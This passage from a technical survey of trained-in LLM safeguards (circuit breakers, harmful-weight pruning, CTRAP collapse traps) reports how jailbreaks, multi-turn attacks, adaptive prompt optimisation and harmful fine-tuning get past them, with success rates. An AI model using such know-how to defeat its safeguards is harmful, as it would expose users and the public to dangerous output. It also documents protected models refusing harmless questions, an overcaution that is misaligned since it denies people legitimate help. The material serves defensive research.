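A protected Llama-3 will usually refuse a direct request for something harmful in the normal way, because the retain set preserved that behaviour. The circuit breaker matters when a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Zou and colleagues report that the model often starts a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful. In other cases the hidden states change earlier. When the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer about making methamphetamine, the change began while the model was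 still processing those words.

Like a Self-Destruct failure, and unlike a refusal, gibberish gives no explanation to someone with a legitimate question. The program may also keep generating nonsense until it reaches its length limit, and any text the model wrote before the output broke down stays on the screen.

The provider of a hosted model can replace the breakdown with a clean halt by monitoring the model's hidden states. Zou and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state of each token in the answer. If the probe flags a token as harmful, the program stops and shows a refusal. They used the probe on models without circuit breakers and set its threshold so that it disrupted about as many ordinary requests as rerouting did. Across five tests, the better of two probes cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared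 with 3.1% for rerouting. On Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for rerouting. The attackers did not know about the probe, so these figures may overstate its effectiveness. Lu and colleagues later used written rules to detect gibberish from a protected model and replace it with a refusal. Both methods run outside the weights, as a filter does.

### The results of 2024

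Zou and colleagues tested the protected models on HarmBench, using a language model to judge the responses and checking its judgments manually. The table shows the results before and after training for some of their ten settings.

| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, plain request | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| Attack success, PAIR | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
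| Attack success, GCG | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| Attack success, attacker supplies the start of the answer | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Attack success, average of all ten settings | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |
| MT-Bench, conversation quality out of 10 | 7.60 → 7.53 | 8.05 → 8.00 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4 → 65.4 | 68.8 → 68.3 |

The training had used none of these attacks. R2D2, an earlier version of Mistral trained specifically against GCG, was more resistant to GCG, at 7.8%, but its average was 31.7% and its MT-Bench score was only 6.00. The protected models dropped about two points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, a small loss that isn't visible in the averages.

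The method also worked on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that accepts images, where it cut the success rate of images optimised to produce harmful answers from 91.0% to 14.3%. In a test of 100 requests for harmful actions through software tools, such as sending a fraudulent email, Llama-3-8B complied with 58% before training and 8% afterwards. When the testers forced the model to begin by calling a tool, compliance fell from 82% to 14%. Zou and colleagues also presented Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B with an average attack success rate of 0.8%, but Cygnet also uses other methods, so the figure does not measure circuit breakers alone.

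### Harmful text that looks harmless in context

These tests used single requests, and Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the published Llama-3 circuit-breaker model with Crescendo, an automated attack that spreads a request over several turns. They chose ten harmful goals that the model refused when asked directly and ran 20 attacks for each. An automated judge rated 54.2% of the attacks successful, only slightly fewer than against the model without circuit breakers. The judge's verdicts didn't always match the researchers' own definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand and confirmed that these worked.

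They then trained a classifier on the model's hidden states to separate tokens of harmful answers from tokens of harmless ones, using Zou and colleagues' two datasets. It was right 99.9% of the time on unseen single-turn examples. When they applied it to the answers from the successful attacks, the share of tokens it labelled harmful generally fell as they included more of the preceding conversation. With the full conversation included, the hidden states of the harmful answers resembled the harmless set more than the harmful one, although the answers' wording had not changed.

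This contradicts the assumption behind circuit breakers. Hidden states also reflect the preceding text, so the same dangerous sentence can produce a hidden state that the training moved or one that it left alone, depending on whether the context resembles those in the calibration set. The separation into turns does not cause this difference, since the classifier gave nearly identical results when the researchers presented the whole exchange as one message.

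Lu and colleagues found a smaller gap when they trained their own circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B. With only single-turn examples in the harmful set, the attack success rate fell from 34% to 18% for Crescendo and from 58.5% to 36.5% for ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack. Their goals, attacking models and judges differed from Bullwinkel and colleagues', which may explain why Crescendo succeeded so much less often. Adding harmful multi-turn conversations to the calibration set lowered the rates to 10% and 16.5%. The weakness therefore comes partly from missing examples, and adding them reduces it, but the developer has to anticipate the kind of conversation after all.

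### Attackers who adapt

The strongest results against circuit breakers come from attacks designed or tuned for them. In July 2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate with a modified attack on the vectors that enter the first layer. Zou and colleagues had measured 9.6% on Llama-3-8B and 15.7% on Mistral-7B for their version of this attack. They called the scenario unrealistically strong, which is fair for a hosted model, whose users can only send text. But anyone who holds the weights can supply such vectors, so the result applies fully to open-weight models. Schwinn concluded that the original robustness claims might be overestimated.

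Attacks with ordinary prompts succeeded too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who had large computing budgets and adapted to each defence. Against circuit breakers, the researchers trained a language model to write prompts, rewarding it when an attack came closer to success, and the attacks succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand to make sure the prompts had not merely fooled the automated judge.

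Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on harmful text to avoid depending on particular attacks, so Nasr and colleagues are not quite accurate in grouping them with defences that train on examples of known attacks. The difference didn't help circuit breakers in Nasr and colleagues' test. Filters would not necessarily have done better. The same researchers got past three of four separate detectors more than 90% of the time, though those attacks hid instructions in material that the model was processing for someone else.

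*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) still describes circuit breakers as holding unseen single-turn attacks to near-zero success rates. That is roughly right for the attacks that Zou and colleagues ran on Llama-3, but not for an attacker who can try repeatedly and learn from the model's replies. The safeguard may still be useful against people who copy a jailbreak from the internet, but a developer cannot treat 3.8% as the highest success rate a determined attacker could reach.

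### Harmless questions about dangerous subjects

Estimates of how often circuit breakers disrupt harmless requests vary widely, mostly because the test questions differ. Zou and colleagues used 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B. The researchers counted improbable text as a refusal, along with phrases like "I'm sorry", because searching for phrases alone would miss answers that had turned into nonsense. The four-point increase on Llama-3-8B means that the safeguard spoils about one harmless request in 25. The Claude filter described in the first section raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, though on different traffic.

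Circuit breakers interfere much more with harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post that appeared within days of the models' release, reports that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on prompts from OR-Bench, a large set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports lower refusal rates, from 16.5% to 27%, for circuit breakers on four models. On three of the four, circuit breakers refused fewer harmless requests than any other defence tested. The exception was Mistral-7B, where circuit breakers refused 27% and the paper's own method refused 8.5%. The paper's table leaves out the unprotected models, so it doesn't show how many of these refusals the safeguards caused.

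One of Lu and colleagues' examples is the question "What are the harmful effects of meth on the human body?" A nurse or a worried parent might ask it, but its hidden states lie close to those of a request for a recipe. The harmful term pushes the recipe request's states away, and whether the harmless question's states move too depends on the retain set. General conversations like those in UltraChat seldom discuss drugs or weapons, so the retain term does little to stop the states of such questions from moving.

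Part of the difficulty is that a hidden state mixes several kinds of information. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* cites work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that hidden states at the end of a user's instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the marker ending the user's turn group by whether the model will refuse. A model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply. The paper criticises circuit breakers for not separating the two properties. The circuit-breaker loss turns the whole vector, including any information about the subject, so it has a good chance of disturbing harmless text on the same subject.

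Lu and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples matters by adding components to Llama-3-8B's training one at a time. The right-hand column shows their average result across four sets of harmless requests, including OR-Bench and XSTest.

| Training | ActorAttack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 9.4% |
| Harmful single-turn examples | 36.5% | 17.1% |
| Plus harmful multi-turn examples | 16.5% | 34.8% |
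| Plus harmless examples on dangerous subjects | 15.0% | 19.8% |
| Plus a term that separates the two | 16.5% | 14.8% |

The multi-turn examples more than halved the success of the attack but doubled the refusals. Scores on benchmarks of general ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 68.3 before any training and 67.7 after training with the multi-turn examples. Exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so a developer who checks only such benchmarks will miss the main drawback, which is the increase in refusals.

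Harmless examples on dangerous subjects recovered much of the loss, but on Mistral-7B they also raised the success rate of a third multi-turn attack, RedQueen, from 11.5% to 30%. In a further test, on a model they do not name, Lu and colleagues found that attack success tended to rise as they added more such examples. With 500 examples and no separation term, multi-turn training hardly reduced attack success. Preserving how a model handles harmless requests near the boundary can evidently also preserve some of its harmful behaviour.

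### Later variants

The separation term in X-Boundary, Lu and colleagues' variant, addresses this problem. They noticed that training tends to move harmful hidden states towards those of refusals, because the retain set holds refusals in place. They therefore push refusals away from harmless text on dangerous subjects:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h'_{\text{refusal}},\, h_{\text{harmless}})\big).$$

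Here $h'_{\text{refusal}}$ comes from the model being trained and $h_{\text{harmless}}$ from the reference copy. On Mistral-7B, the extra term brought RedQueen's success rate back down to 13.5%. Some of X-Boundary's advantage on OR-Bench comes from training on prompts from the same source as the test. XSTest and OKTest, whose questions people wrote by hand, provide better evidence, and on these X-Boundary also refused far fewer harmless requests than circuit breakers trained with the same harmful data. But on a fourth set of harmless requests, PHTest, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate still doubled from about 14% to 29%.

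*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism in more general terms: the circuit-breaker loss has no part that separates harmless hidden states from harmful ones, and none that gathers the harmful ones together. The paper proposes a triplet loss, which compares three vectors. For harmful text it has the form

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h', p) - d(h', h) + m\big),$$

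where $d$ measures distance, $p$ is a target and $m$ a margin. The term stops pushing only when the new hidden state $h'$ is closer to the target than to the old hidden state $h$ by at least $m$. If $d$ is ordinary distance and $m$ is 1, a hidden state 3 units from the target and 5 from its old position adds nothing to the loss. One that is 3 units from both adds 1. A similar term applies to harmless text.

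Another variant, RepBend, tries to replace gibberish with a refusal. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, reward the trained model for moving harmful hidden states far from their old positions and for making them resemble one another. Making them similar should steer the model towards one consistent, refusal-like response. Two further terms keep the hidden states and word probabilities of safe text close to the original. Circuit breakers stop pushing harmful states once they reach a right angle to their old direction, but distance has no such limit, so RepBend's reward can keep growing, restrained only by the other terms and the fixed number of training steps. Yousefpour and colleagues report reductions in attack success of up to 95% and better results than circuit breakers, but they were comparing their own method, as Lu and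 colleagues were.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, may need different treatment. Lu and colleagues applied circuit breakers to two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. On the version based on Llama-8B, circuit breakers reduced compliance with plain harmful requests only from 55.4% to 52.8%, whereas X-Boundary reduced it to 13.3%. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models represent text differently from ordinary chat models. X-Boundary was less effective against ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack that still succeeded in 34% of attempts.

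## Pruning: deleting the weights that produce harmful text

Circuit breakers train a model to become incoherent when it writes harmful text. Pruning is a blunter approach that deletes the weights the model needs to write such text. It sets chosen weights to zero so that they have no effect on the model's calculations, and engineers first used it to make networks smaller and faster. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, a study from April 2026, uses pruning to investigate how a model stores its ability to produce harmful text. Deleting at most one weight in 25,000 steeply reduced the harmful output of three models in most tests.

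### Scoring a weight

Deleting billions of weights one at a time to see what each does would take far too long. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, estimated all the effects at once, for networks that they wanted to shrink before training. Deleting a weight $w$ changes it by $-w$, so, going by the gradient, the loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx -w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

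*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the original SNIP score as the absolute value of this product. The sign hardly matters when the goal is only to find weights the network can do without.

The pruning study scores each weight $w$ by $s = w\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $L$ is the loss on harmful answers, and keeps the sign of $s$. Deleting a weight with negative $s$ raises the loss, so the model becomes less likely to write those answers, while deleting one with positive $s$ makes them more likely. To decide which weights to protect, the researchers compute the same product on ordinary text and take its absolute value.

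Four invented weights show why the two scores differ:

| Weight | Value | Gradient, harmful text | Signed score | Gradient, ordinary text | Unsigned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.40 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.30 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.02 | −0.1 | 0.02 |

Suppose the developer picks two candidates for deletion and protects one weight. A and C have the most negative scores on harmful text, but C also has the largest score on ordinary text, so the developer protects it and deletes only A. This raises the loss on harmful text by about 0.40.

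If the developer used unsigned scores to choose which weights to delete, the candidates would be A and B. Deleting one would raise the loss by 0.40 and deleting the other would lower it by 0.40, leaving no net change. If the developer used signed scores to choose which weights to protect, they would protect D, whose score on ordinary text is −0.02, and delete C, because its score of +0.42 suggests that the model would do better on ordinary text without it. The researchers distrust that suggestion because the sign is sensitive to noise. The estimate is also reliable only near a weight's current value, and deletion moves C from 0.6 to zero. A large score of either sign still shows that performance on ordinary text is sensitive to the weight. In the researchers' comparisons, signed scores for deletion and unsigned scores for protection gave the best trade-off.

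### Choosing what to delete

The harmful half of the calibration set came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The researchers disabled each model's refusals, recorded its answers to 512 requests, and used 412 of them to compute scores and 100 to choose settings. The ordinary half was 412 Alpaca instructions with their original answers. Wei, Huang and colleagues had already removed the safety-related prompts from Alpaca for *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), which showed that deleting the weights responsible for refusal can jailbreak a model.

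Two settings control the deletion: the share of weights that become candidates and the share that the developer protects. Among the combinations that brought harmfulness on the 100 validation requests below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers chose the one with the best accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. If no combination met that threshold, they chose the least harmful one that kept at least 90% of the original accuracy. For a later comparison of different abilities, they report meeting a stricter limit, with utility at least 95% of the unpruned model's.

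The candidates for deletion made up 0.004% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.001% in Qwen2.5-14B and 0.0007% in Qwen2.5-32B, all trained to follow instructions. That is roughly 150,000 to 320,000 weights per model, minus any that were protected.

### How much harmful output remained

The researchers tested the pruned models on 150 requests from another collection, HEx-PHI, and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. The result is an average degree of harm, so it is not directly comparable with an attack success rate. When an attacker supplied the first words of the answer, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on Llama and from 0.17 to almost zero on Qwen2.5-14B. Other tests gave more mixed results:

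| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a known jailbreak | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Prompt with 256 examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| After fine-tuning on harmless instructions | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

The hardest test disabled the model's refusals and supplied the start of the answer. Pruning lowered Llama's score only from 0.67 to 0.35 in this test, and pruned Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46. On the AdvBench validation requests, the researchers report reductions of more than 90% in all three models under the same combined attack, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by up to ten points. Those requests come from the same collection as the ones used to select the weights for pruning. The protection therefore probably weakens on unfamiliar requests, though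 different pruning settings may explain some of the gap.

None of the tests involved an attacker who keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the pruned model's answers, which is how Nasr and colleagues defeated circuit breakers.

### From one kind of harm to another

Deleting weights chosen from examples of one kind of harm also reduced harmful answers of other kinds. To see why, the researchers compared the sets of weights by their Jaccard index, the number of weights that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. In all three models, the sets for two harmful categories overlapped more with each other than either did with the set for TriviaQA.

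TriviaQA is a weak comparison because its answers are short facts, while many harmful answers are long sets of instructions. Some of the overlap may come from the form these harmful answers share. Harmless instructions on related subjects, such as storing pesticides or securing a network, would test the explanation better.

Two controls support the choice of weights. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Deleting the next-ranked weights instead of the top-ranked ones reduced harmfulness less, especially under the combined attack.

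A model fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow field, such as medicine, sometimes starts giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Deleting the weights for harmful answers only occasionally reduced this effect. Choosing the weights from examples of the bad advice itself reduced it more, but the pruned models still learned the narrow bad advice as well as unpruned ones did.

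### Recognising harm without writing it

A content moderator needs a model that can recognize a request for a phishing email and explain what is wrong with it. The researchers tested both abilities and report that pruning barely reduced them. In most of these tests, they had to supply the first words of the answer because the pruned models otherwise refused.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
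|---|---|---|
| Quality of explanations, out of 5 | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Refusal to explain, with no words supplied | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |
| Refusal to classify, with no words supplied | 2% → 18% | 0% → 91% |

"Almost intact" overstates the result, because pruned Llama calls nearly a third of harmless requests harmful, which would make it a poor moderator. The refusals are a bigger practical problem. Pruned Qwen can still explain why a request is harmful, but it almost always refuses when a user simply asks it to. The researchers' interpretation is that the ability still works but an over-active refusal blocks it. That is a reasonable account of the model's internals, but for the user the refusal is still a false trigger.

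### What a 5% loss can hide

TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68% to 64% on Llama and from 69% to 65% on Qwen2.5-14B, a relative loss of about 6% for both. Average accuracy on other benchmarks fell by about 8% on Llama and 6% on Qwen. The models are therefore close to the 95% limit, and slightly beyond it on some measures.

Even if the models met the limit exactly, pruning could still damage performance on rare tasks, because these count for little in an average. The researchers looked for such damage by asking harmless questions about financial advice, a field close to requests that models learn to refuse, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The two Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but began with an apology 73% and 46% of the time.

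If financial advice made up 1% of Llama's use, its extra refusals would lower the share of requests it answers by about 0.7 percentage points, well within a 5% allowance. A model could even refuse every request for a task that makes up 5% of its use and still pass. Toxicology, computer security and crime fiction are also close to subjects that models refuse, so a developer would have to test each such field separately and set a limit for each.

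### Does harmful text have its own mechanism?

The study's argument resembles one from neurology. If damage to one part of the brain impairs speech but not understanding, and damage to another part does the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on different structures. In the models studied, deleting one set of weights reduced harmful answers but left refusal working. Deleting another set, which hardly overlapped with the first, reduced refusal but left the models able to give harmful answers.

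If deleting certain weights stops harmful text, the model depends on those weights to produce it under the test conditions, but the weights don't necessarily generate the text. They might normally suppress refusal, so that a pruned model simply refuses more. Llama's refusals did rise, from 35% to 59% in one test. The researchers therefore repeated the measurements with refusals disabled, and harmfulness still fell substantially in the models with full safety training, so increased refusal explains only part of the effect.

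Ordinary ability survives partly by design, because the method exempts the weights that matter most to ordinary text. The study found that enough other weights remained for the deletion to work, which was not guaranteed. In Llama, the researchers could not remove the ability to recognise harm without wrecking the model's general use of language.

How well pruning separates harmful from ordinary ability also depends on how developers trained the model. When allowed to lower TriviaQA accuracy by up to five points, pruning cut harmfulness by 92% in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B but by only 47% in the version without that training. OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its intermediate stages, shows a similar change. With refusals disabled and a loss of up to ten points allowed, the reduction was 38.5% after the model had learned to imitate good answers and 94.1% after it had also trained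 on pairs of better and worse answers. Qwen models without instruction training are an exception, perhaps because the text they learned from already contained refusals. Model size also mattered, as the researchers could not separate harmful from ordinary ability in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

These results, supported by those from the financial questions, suggest that the deleted weights may instead be used for any text resembling the material that safety training taught a model to refuse, whether or not it is harmful. The weights are also few but widely spread, whereas "mechanism" suggests a compact part. Deleting refusal weights in five to seven neighbouring layers removed refusal as effectively as deleting them throughout the model. For harmful text, deleting the weights in any one quarter of a model was never enough, and deleting them in half was enough only in Llama.

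An earlier version was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, and in its abstract the researchers said they "demonstrate" a compact set of weights distinct from those behind harmless abilities. In a revised abstract, they say only that the results suggest that key components of harmful generation are separable. The evidence supports this weaker claim, which is enough for a safeguard.

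### A deletion has no trigger

Unlike a trap, which acts only when triggered, a deletion affects every prompt, because the weights are missing from every calculation. An attacker therefore has no trigger to avoid, and a user won't run into a sudden failure. The pruned model usually declines in plain words instead of returning an error or gibberish. Number formats should also matter less, because a weight of zero stays exactly zero after rounding in the 8-bit scheme described earlier.

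Pruning removes a capability permanently for every user, so a provider can't give a vetted toxicologist the full model without keeping a second copy of the weights. It also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, so it makes sense for open-weight models only before their first release.

Unlike a model with Self-Destruct, a pruned model can still be fine-tuned for ordinary work, but people can also retrain it for harm. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored harmful answers in all three models. StrongREJECT sometimes overrated these answers, so the researchers asked another language model to rate how useful each would be to a malicious person, on a scale from 1 to 10. Unpruned models with the same fine-tuning had a median of 9. The pruned models received more scores between 1 and 4, often for answers that kept the numbered steps of real instructions but left out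 anything usable. Thirty examples are very few, so the result gives no assurance against someone who trains on thousands.

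## CTRAP: collapse set off by harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on just thirty harmful examples restored part of what pruning had removed. CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", is designed to make such fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability to write, leaving the attacker with a model that repeats one word. It is meant to stay inactive until then, and a harmful prompt alone does not set it off.

### The first self-destructing models

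The idea of a model that resists only harmful retraining is older than CTRAP. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training a model so that it stays useful for its intended tasks but gives an adversary no head start on a harmful one. A pretrained model normally learns a new task from far fewer examples than a model with random weights. They measured this advantage as

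$$\mathcal{E} = \max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the pretrained weights, $\theta^r$ for random ones, $D_n$ for $n$ examples of the harmful task, $f$ for a way of fine-tuning and $M$ for the performance afterwards. If $\mathcal{E}$ is zero or less, the adversary might as well start from scratch.

Their training program simulates the attack. It repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task, checks how well the copy performs, and changes the original weights so that the next copy will do worse. The training objective also includes a term that keeps the model good at the desired task. They tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify each person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify the person's gender after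 the researchers replaced every pronoun with "they". With 16 simulated steps, the attacked model identified gender about as well as a model with random weights, even though the attackers trained for up to 1,000 steps and tried 50 combinations of settings. A version without simulated steps gave no protection.

The model in this experiment learned the harmful task slowly and could still identify professions, so it did not destroy itself, despite the name. Henderson and colleagues left open whether people could fine-tune such a model for tasks its developer had not trained it on.

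### The case against selective unlearning

Yi and colleagues wanted the whole model to fail because they doubt that a developer can block only the harmful knowledge. They tested two unlearning methods on Llama2-7B: RepNoise, the Representation Noising method from the first section, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to give harmful answers a lower probability than it did before. They then fine-tuned both models on 500 harmful examples. Both began with a higher loss than an unprotected model, but the difference had disappeared after about 400 steps, or about eight passes through the examples at the paper's usual batch size of 10.

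The harmful answers also returned, though less often with NPO. In the paper's detailed results for 500 examples, the attack success rate was 53.4% with RepNoise, 44.2% with NPO and 52.6% with no protection.

Yi and colleagues attribute the return of harmful behaviour after unlearning to the model's general adaptability. Unlearning leaves its ability to reason and learn intact, so it can relearn harmful behaviour from a few hundred examples. But the same curves would appear if unlearning had only hidden the knowledge and fine-tuning uncovered it. Better unlearning could solve that problem, but not the problem of general adaptability. The paper doesn't include a comparison with a model that had never seen the harmful material, which would help to separate the two explanations.

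### What the training rewards

CTRAP's collapse loss is low when the model predicts one fixed token $e$ regardless of the text before it:

$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta; D) = \text{average over } D \text{ of } \left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(e \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ its answer, $|y|$ the answer's length and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before token $t$. In the paper's examples, $e$ is the word "error". If a model gives "error" a probability of 0.5 at the first position of a two-token answer and 0.25 at the second, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04. A model that always writes "error" has a loss of zero.

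Training the model on this loss directly would ruin it for everyone. Yi and colleagues instead apply the loss to weights that the model does not yet have:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell(\theta; D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}});\, D_{\text{general}}\big).$$

The first term is ordinary alignment training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and help with everyday ones. Its data are 5,000 harmful requests with safe answers and 5,000 everyday conversations from UltraChat.

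The second term simulates an attacker's fine-tuning. The program takes one gradient-descent step of size $\alpha$ on 5,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, which gives a hypothetical set of weights. It measures the collapse loss of those weights on the UltraChat conversations, then adjusts the real weights so that the same harmful step would bring the model closer to collapse. Yi and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, which controls how much this term counts, to 0.1.

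The procedure takes 2.8 times as long as ordinary alignment training and needs 6.7 GB of extra memory. The provider runs the procedure once, before any customer fine-tunes the model.

(In describing their training curves, Yi and colleagues write that the collapse loss rises as the trap acts. By their own formula it must fall, and the attacked models' answers, which consist mostly of "error", agree with the formula.)

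### One update on a toy model

An invented model with two weights, $h$ and $w$, shows how one update can prepare a collapse without causing it. The weight $h$ measures how far the model complies with harmful requests, from 0 to 1, and its harmful loss is $\tfrac12(1-h)^2$. At each word, the model writes "error" with probability

$$p = \sigma(wh - 7), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

It starts with $h = 0$ and $w = 0$, so $p$ is 0.09%, or about one word in 1,100.

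The gradient of the harmful loss with respect to $h$ is $-(1-h)$, which is −1 at the start. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the simulated step takes $h$ to 0.5 and doesn't change $w$. Because $w$ is still zero, the probability of "error" remains 0.09%, and the collapse loss is 7.00. The collapse loss's derivative with respect to $w$ is $-(1-p)h$, or about −0.5. If the learning rate times $\lambda$ is 4, the update raises $w$ from 0 to 2. The same simulated step would then give a probability of 0.25% and a collapse loss of 6.00.

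Suppose the alignment loss holds the real $h$ at zero. The model then behaves exactly as before, because $w$ has no effect while $h$ is zero. Further updates keep raising $w$, and by the time it reaches 28, a small change in $h$ makes a large difference:

| Compliance $h$ after fine-tuning | Probability of "error" at each word |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% |

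The toy model omits an effect that favours the attacker. Real harmful examples consist of fluent sentences, so training on them also penalises the language model for writing "error", which would lower $w$ in the toy model. An attack therefore pushes the language model towards collapse while also repairing it, and the formula does not show which effect is stronger.

### Results after harmful fine-tuning

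Yi and colleagues considered a provider that fine-tunes its model on data that customers upload. The attacker chooses the data, while the provider controls the learning rate and the number of steps. The table shows attack success rates on 1,000 test requests, measured by running a moderation model on each request and its answer. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary alignment training and the second is for CTRAP.

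| Fine-tuning data | Gemma2-9B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 7.1% → 2.7% | 13.0% → 2.2% | 6.1% → 1.3% |
| 300 harmful examples | 43.8% → 2.5% | 36.4% → 2.7% | 21.7% → 2.1% |
| 400 harmful examples | 58.2% → 7.2% | 44.0% → 12.8% | 30.6% → 1.2% |
| 500 harmful examples | 65.5% → 11.3% | 52.6% → 30.7% | 36.7% → 1.6% |
| Mixture, 5% harmful | 4.7% → 1.7% | 9.8% → 3.1% | 7.2% → 1.8% |
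| Mixture, 25% harmful | 28.4% → 3.3% | 30.2% → 5.0% | 21.8% → 0.9% |

CTRAP works best on Qwen2-7B, where the rate stays near 1% or 2% throughout. On Llama2-7B it withstands up to 300 examples, then fails quickly as more are added. The largest attack is the most successful on both Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B, the opposite of what should happen if the collapse deepens as harmful training continues, as Yi and colleagues describe. Perhaps the fluent examples eventually repair the model, as in the toy, or the training moves beyond the region that a single simulated step had prepared. These results give no reason to think Llama2-7B would withstand 1,000 examples.

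A low rate also doesn't show that the model collapsed, since a polite refusal counts as safe. The evidence for collapse consists of training curves and a few sample answers. In one, the model responds to a question about the origin of LSD with four or five normal words, then repeats "error" over and over. Yi and colleagues report no benchmarks of general ability after an attack, which would have shown how much ability the model retained.

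Comparisons with other defences need some care, because one of the paper's tables has identical figures for two of them and another has two rows swapped. CTRAP had the lowest average in every setting except the mixtures on Llama2-7B, where it averaged 3.6% and Booster averaged 3.1%. Booster also simulates a harmful step but tries to weaken its effect.

### What harmless fine-tuning shows

To test harmless fine-tuning, Yi and colleagues trained each model on 500 examples of an ordinary task. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST2), sorting news articles into four categories (AGNEWS), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives the accuracy after fine-tuning, first for ordinary alignment training and then for CTRAP.

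| Task | Gemma2-9B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 94.0% → 94.2% | 92.7% → 92.3% | 92.4% → 94.5% |
| AGNEWS | 86.6% → 86.5% | 85.9% → 85.9% | 84.2% → 82.4% |
| GSM8K | 50.7% → 53.8% | 10.9% → 10.8% | 60.5% → 57.5% |

Katz and colleagues' overflow trap made every fine-tuning run fail, including the harmless ones, but CTRAP allows fine-tuning on these three tasks. Two of them would hardly reveal a partial collapse, because the right answer is a single word or label. A model that wrote "error" at every tenth word would still classify most reviews correctly. GSM8K is better evidence because its solutions run to several sentences. The three models' average score on it is the same with and without the trap.

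All of these scores come from models that had just been trained on the task being tested, and that training could have restored abilities that planting the trap had damaged. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, tested models with CTRAP before any further fine-tuning and found large losses. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 60.2% on GSM8K and from 57.2% to 27.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 fields. The model's compliance with XSTest's harmless questions that sound dangerous also fell, from 98.4% to 80.0%. The other two models lost ability as well.

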